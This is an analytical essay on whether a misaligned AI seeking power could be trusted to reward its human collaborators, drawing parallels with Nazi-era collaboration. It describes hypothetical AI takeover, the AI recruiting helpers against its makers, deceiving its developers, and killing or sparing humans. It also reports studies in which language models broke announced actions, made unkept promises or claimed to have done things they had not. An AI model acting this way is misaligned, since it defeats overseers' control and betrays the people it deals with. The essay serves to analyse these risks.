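AI researchers call an AI system misaligned if its aims conflict with those of its makers or of humanity in general. Such a system might be able to achieve its aims only by taking power from its makers, and might be too weak to do this alone. It would then need people to give it access to computers, move money for it or keep quiet about what they had seen, and it could offer them safety, wealth or high office once it had won. If it succeeded, it would be a dominant AI, so powerful that no court, government or army could make it keep its word.

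The AI's human helpers would be in roughly the same position as collaborators in 1940. They would be strengthening one side in return for a reward that is due only once that side no longer has to provide it.

Published work on AI deals mostly with other kinds of bargain and gives much less attention to individual humans who take an AI's side, so most predictions about them have to be inferred from history, and here from the history of one government. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask whether humanity as a whole could let a young AI grow in return for a share of the universe's resources. Other work covers deals in which humans would pay the AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early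 schemers* looks at misaligned AIs that have little chance of winning control of the future, so a deal might be close to their best option. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes offers of money or computing power to an AI that does its job in good faith or turns itself in.

### Offers that fall due after victory

An AI that put off its commitments until after victory, as Hitler usually did, would make warm but vague offers. It would tell its helpers, much as Hitler told Pétain at Montoire, that they would have their due place, but not what they would get or who would decide whether they had earned it. They could test the offer by asking for a definite amount, or for part of the reward while the outcome was still open. If the AI refused both and kept asking for help, they would have good reason to stop helping.

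The comparison weakens because Hitler had to consider rival claimants such as France and Spain, while an AI could talk to a million people separately and promise each of them the same office. An AI that expects to answer to nobody could also break any promise, so it would have less need to be vague and might as well offer a specific sum. So although a vague offer would be a bad sign, details would not make it much more reassuring.

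### A future without a place for helpers

Hitler's plans left no room for a Lithuanian state, and an AI's plans might similarly leave no room for humans, including those who had helped it, even if it did not hate them. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if an AI held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive, they would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth that might boil the oceans.

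Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI with some taste for keeping promises would probably satisfy it in a way that didn't benefit humans. They compare this to ice cream. Evolution gave people appetites that helped their ancestors survive and have children, and people now satisfy those appetites with a dessert that helps with neither. Training might similarly give an AI a preference that looks like promise-keeping in ordinary conditions but leads to something else once the AI has many more options.

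Helpers could ask the AI what people would do in the world it was planning, and why it would want them there. Its answers would be weak evidence, since collaborators heard nothing like what Hitler told his inner circle on 16 July 1941. Anything the AI wrote without expecting helpers to read it would be stronger evidence.

The Nazis needed the land where Lithuanians and Ukrainians lived. An AI might want enormous amounts of energy and material, but most energy and material lies beyond the Earth, so the AI's aims might conflict much less directly with human survival. On the other hand, Hitler had wanted land in the east since the 1920s, and a careful reader could have known that. Nobody knows what a future AI would want, and the AI might not know either.

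### Promises that bind only one copy

Many copies of an AI can run at once, and its developers or the AI itself can replace it with a stronger version. The copy that recruits a helper may have no say over what other copies or later versions do. Like Abetz in Paris, it could make promises sincerely but have little power to keep them.

The published argument is mostly about successors. Yudkowsky and Soares think weaker AIs may well keep deals, especially if their makers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they regard the superintelligence that grows out of such an AI as a different person, who need not feel bound by what the weaker one said. They point out that most adults do not feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four, though they warn against pushing the analogy too far. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that promise what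 they cannot do, draws on an older result from the theory of how software agents communicate, that one agent cannot directly commit another.

Human institutions have the same difficulty. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* fears that AI companies will make human promises in general less credible by promising their models good long-term treatment, because no company can be sure it will have the power to provide it.

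Helpers should therefore be suspicious if separate copies describe the reward differently, or if the copy making the offer cannot explain how its successor would learn of the promise and why the successor would keep it. But copies of one AI would probably have much more in common than Abetz and Hitler did. They come from the same training, may want nearly the same things, and might predict each other's decisions quite accurately. Their agreement would protect helpers only if they agreed to reward them. Several German offices wanted to use Vlasov, but Hitler still refused.

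### Taking helpers' assets while the contest lasts

The war economy explanation applies fairly directly to an AI. An AI fighting for control would need money, computing power, electricity and people who can move things, and it could take these most easily from those who had already given it access to their accounts and buildings. Its demands on them would grow whenever it was in trouble, as Germany's demands on Vichy did after 1941.

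The economist Henry Thompson has worked out when a powerful AI would hold back. In Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the AI cares nothing for humans and wants the zinc they own. It could seize everything at once, but people would then have little reason to produce more. It could instead take a regular share, which Thompson calls taxing, and leave them enough to make work worthwhile. If people can neither punish the AI nor get away from it, it taxes when

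δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets by seizing everything in the first period, s is what it can seize in each later period from people who have mostly stopped working, and T is the tax it could collect every period. δ discounts later benefits, as in Powell's formula.

As an invented example, suppose S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40. By seizing everything, the AI gains 60 today and loses 30 in every later period. It will tax instead of seizing if δ is at least 60/90, or two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

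That is less convincing before the AI has won. Suppose it has a δ of 0.9 but thinks there is an even chance that humans will shut it down before the next period. Its effective δ is then 0.45, so it does better by taking everything now. Thompson does not make this calculation, but it follows from his formula. It also resembles the reasoning of the officials who kept Ukraine's collective farms.

Even the better outcome in this model rewards helpers poorly, since a taxed person gets nothing back. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery, in which a patient AI would feed and educate the people it owned and give them medical care to keep them productive. His result also requires humans to have something to contribute. He thinks they would, even in work the AI could do better, such as making zinc, because the AI would have more valuable uses for its computing power. But this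 would give an AI reason to keep people only if their work was worth more than the land and energy needed to support them, and with cheap enough machines it might not be.

The comparison with Germany is weaker for a related reason. Germany had to take what it lacked from other countries, but a very capable AI might earn or build what it needed and never have to take anything from its helpers.

### When the help is no longer needed

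The first four explanations concern what an AI might want or be able to do. Lost leverage would matter whatever the AI's aims, because a dominant AI that broke a promise would lose little help and face no penalty. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about humanity and cite other history in support, such as the treaties that European colonists broke once Native American tribes could no longer resist. They add in a note that some European factions mostly kept their treaties.

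Greenblatt of Redwood Research comes closest to mentioning the helpers themselves. He lists reasons why an AI might kill fewer people during a takeover, and one is that doing so could help it keep human allies "for some transitional period". He does not say what would happen to those allies afterwards.

How long helpers kept their leverage would depend on what they contributed. An engineer who lets the AI into a data centre has given it everything it wanted from him, and he cannot take the help back once it has copied itself elsewhere. A technician who keeps a power station running can stop at any time, so the AI has reason to treat her well until it has robots or other people who can do the job. The warning signs would be requests for a single irreversible step or for help in training a replacement. Another would be the AI discouraging helpers from talking to one another, since together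 they might be able to withdraw something it could not replace.

The German record is too optimistic a guide in one respect. Vichy always had something left to withhold from Germany, even if it seldom did so, whereas a dominant AI might permanently stop needing people. But the record may also be too pessimistic, because collaborators mostly wanted countries, armies and treaties, while an AI's helpers might ask for something trivial by its standards. Slovakia, which also asked for little, kept its state for years.

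### Would a promise to spare people be cheap to keep?

AI researchers have argued about whether a powerful AI would leave humans a small share of its resources, but none of them denies that the share would be small. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more, though probably still less than a billionth.

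An AI would therefore need only a small motive to spare people. It might care about them slightly, or someone else, such as aliens it met later, might offer it something in return for keeping them alive. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, a proposed bargain between parties that cannot communicate but can predict what each other would do. He puts the chance that some small motive would exist at about 85 per cent. He also sees about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, several AIs might be racing each other, or the AI might never get round to such a minor matter. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

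Even so, he expects about half of the people now alive to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. Part of the reason is that killing many people might make the takeover easier, and a weak motive to spare them would not prevent that. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so these figures are best read as his opinion.

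Yudkowsky thinks we cannot infer that an AI would spare humanity from how little it would have to give up. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell to collect its energy. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would lose the AI about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77.18, and Arnault does not give that amount to everyone who would like it. The example counters the view that an AI would spare us simply because the loss would be small. But rich people do give away sums of that size when they have a motive, so the example is weaker against Greenblatt, who says that the AI would also need one.

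The disagreement is therefore mostly about motive. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would gain only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion by killing people. He gives roughly even odds that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He has also argued that humans, the only intelligent species we know of, spend far more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures, so it would be odd to be sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Soares answered that there are many ways of caring about the wishes of weaker beings, and that most of them, taken to extremes, would not leave humans alive and well. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

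I find Christiano's doubt about extreme confidence persuasive, but one species is very little evidence about how often an AI would turn out kind.

Writers also disagree about how a takeover would go. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than wait for industrial growth to kill them. If he is right, human helpers might be valuable during the fighting, and the AI would have a reason to look after them until it was over. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with humans or avoid them. But that argument is about how powerful agents treat each other, and a dominant AI would by definition have no human equals.

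Most of this debate is about the bare survival of humanity in general. Keeping a few thousand loyal helpers in luxury would take even fewer resources than keeping everyone alive, which is the best reason to think an AI might reward them. But none of the motives in the debate gives an AI a reason to favor helpers over anyone else. An AI that spared people out of slight kindness might also spare those who had fought it, and the helpers would then have gained nothing by helping.

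### Could an AI make its word believable?

Even an AI that meant to keep its promises would have to convince people that it would. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a laboratory whose AI is nearly ready, while a reckless competitor is two months from building one that would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's AI. Both sides badly need a deal, and the AI may be able to commit itself to keeping one. But the humans cannot tell an AI that has done so from one that is lying, or is mistaken about how it will think after it becomes much more intelligent. They compare the humans to a buyer who badly needs a car but cannot rely on the dealer's assurances, because he cannot tell a working used car from a broken one.

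Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem has a solution in principle. In 2014 MIRI published work on programs that could read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperated only if it could prove that its opponent would cooperate with it. Any two versions of FairBot cooperated, even if they were written in different programming languages. Humans cannot read an AI in this way. An AI could give them tools for doing so, but if it was clever enough to build the tools, it might also be clever enough to rig them. This is a strong objection to relying on the AI's own tools, but a weaker one to methods that humans develop and test themselves, though Yudkowsky and Soares think those methods are nowhere near good enough.

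If the AI paid in advance, its helpers would not have to judge its intentions. In another of Thompson's models, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, so it has no reason to leave them anything for later. The humans respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so if it is patient enough, it pays first and collects afterwards. Thompson took the idea from a study of bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa. Advance payment would suit the technician at the power station better than the engineer at the data centre, whose contribution already exists. Money in a bank is no safer than a promise if the AI will eventually control the bank, so the only secure payment is one the helpers can use up before the AI wins.

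Thompson also suggests that an AI might choose to limit itself, for example by fixing its tax rate, because people work harder when they expect to keep more. Rulers have sometimes done this, but they usually had subjects or rivals who could make trouble for them if they broke the commitment, and a dominant AI would not.

A truly honest AI would keep its promises without outside enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce one. They think humans have a sense of honour because a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than a precise sense of when cheating would damage one's reputation. AI training works differently and would probably not produce the same shortcut. But developers can reward honesty directly, which evolution could not do, so the human case does not show that they must fail. The greater difficulty is that an AI recruiting people to act against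 its makers has probably deceived those makers already. It could still be loyal to its friends, as some human conspirators are, but helpers would have to believe that it was honest with them but not with the people who had trained it.

Reputation might partly substitute for honesty if several powerful AIs existed. Thompson shows that a patient AI will treat people better if they can move to a rival. An AI might also keep promises to humans so that other AIs would trust it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could keep its word only to those who can tell promise-keepers from cheats, and other AIs would know that humans can't. Germany's partners watched how it treated the others, but a dominant AI with no equals would have no such audience.

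### How present systems treat promises

No experiment can test a dominant AI, but researchers have measured how current language models handle promises in settings where the models had no real power over anyone.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six simple games. In one, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally. With three players, someone who announces a contribution of five and then gives nothing gains 2.5 tokens, while each of the others loses 2.5. Across all the games, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6 per cent of cases. They did so 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense, as in the token game.

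These were hardly promises in the usual sense, because the researchers assigned the announcements to the models, told them to maximise their own payout and had them play each game once. The 56.6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would break a promise of its own. But breaking an announcement carried no penalty in these games, and a dominant AI would face none either. Reading the models' written reasoning would have given little warning, since most models usually showed no awareness that they were breaking the announcement when they did so.

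A more realistic study followed in August 2026. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from a simulated market where AI agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Each agent began with $500 and could send goods or money to the others. The researchers classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false statement of fact, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. They then checked whether the agents kept their promises to transfer money or goods.

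Agents kept 56.9 per cent of the transfer promises in misaligned emails and only 31.5 per cent of those in neutral ones. Even in the misaligned emails, more than two promises in five went unkept. The same agents wrote both kinds of email, so the gap does not mean that dishonest agents are more trustworthy. All four models with enough promises to compare kept a higher share in misaligned emails, but four models are too few to rule out chance by the usual standard (p = 0.063). One possible reason for the gap is that agents fixing prices together needed each other's continued cooperation, as Germany and Finland did. But price-fixing made up only about a fifth of the misaligned emails, and the study did not test this explanation.

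Li and colleagues also looked for signs that stronger models took advantage of weaker ones and found none. This is mildly encouraging, but all the agents competed in the same market and depended on customers or suppliers. No humans took part, so the study cannot show how the agents would have treated a human partner.

In an October 2026 paper, Tang and colleagues studied promises that fail because the promiser cannot keep them. They used 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow morning. A chatbot that runs only when somebody writes to it cannot send that reminder, whatever it intends. Four small open models, given no tools and not told about these limits, gave a faulty reply 45.9 per cent of the time. They promised something they could not do in 37.2 per cent of replies and said they had already done it in 8.7 per cent. When their instructions stated the limits, the failure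 rate fell to 25 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of cases, though it also judged its own replies.

A dominant AI would not have this problem, since it could deliver almost any reward. The weaker system that did the recruiting might well have it, and could promise a helper a reward in good faith without knowing whether it could ever deliver.
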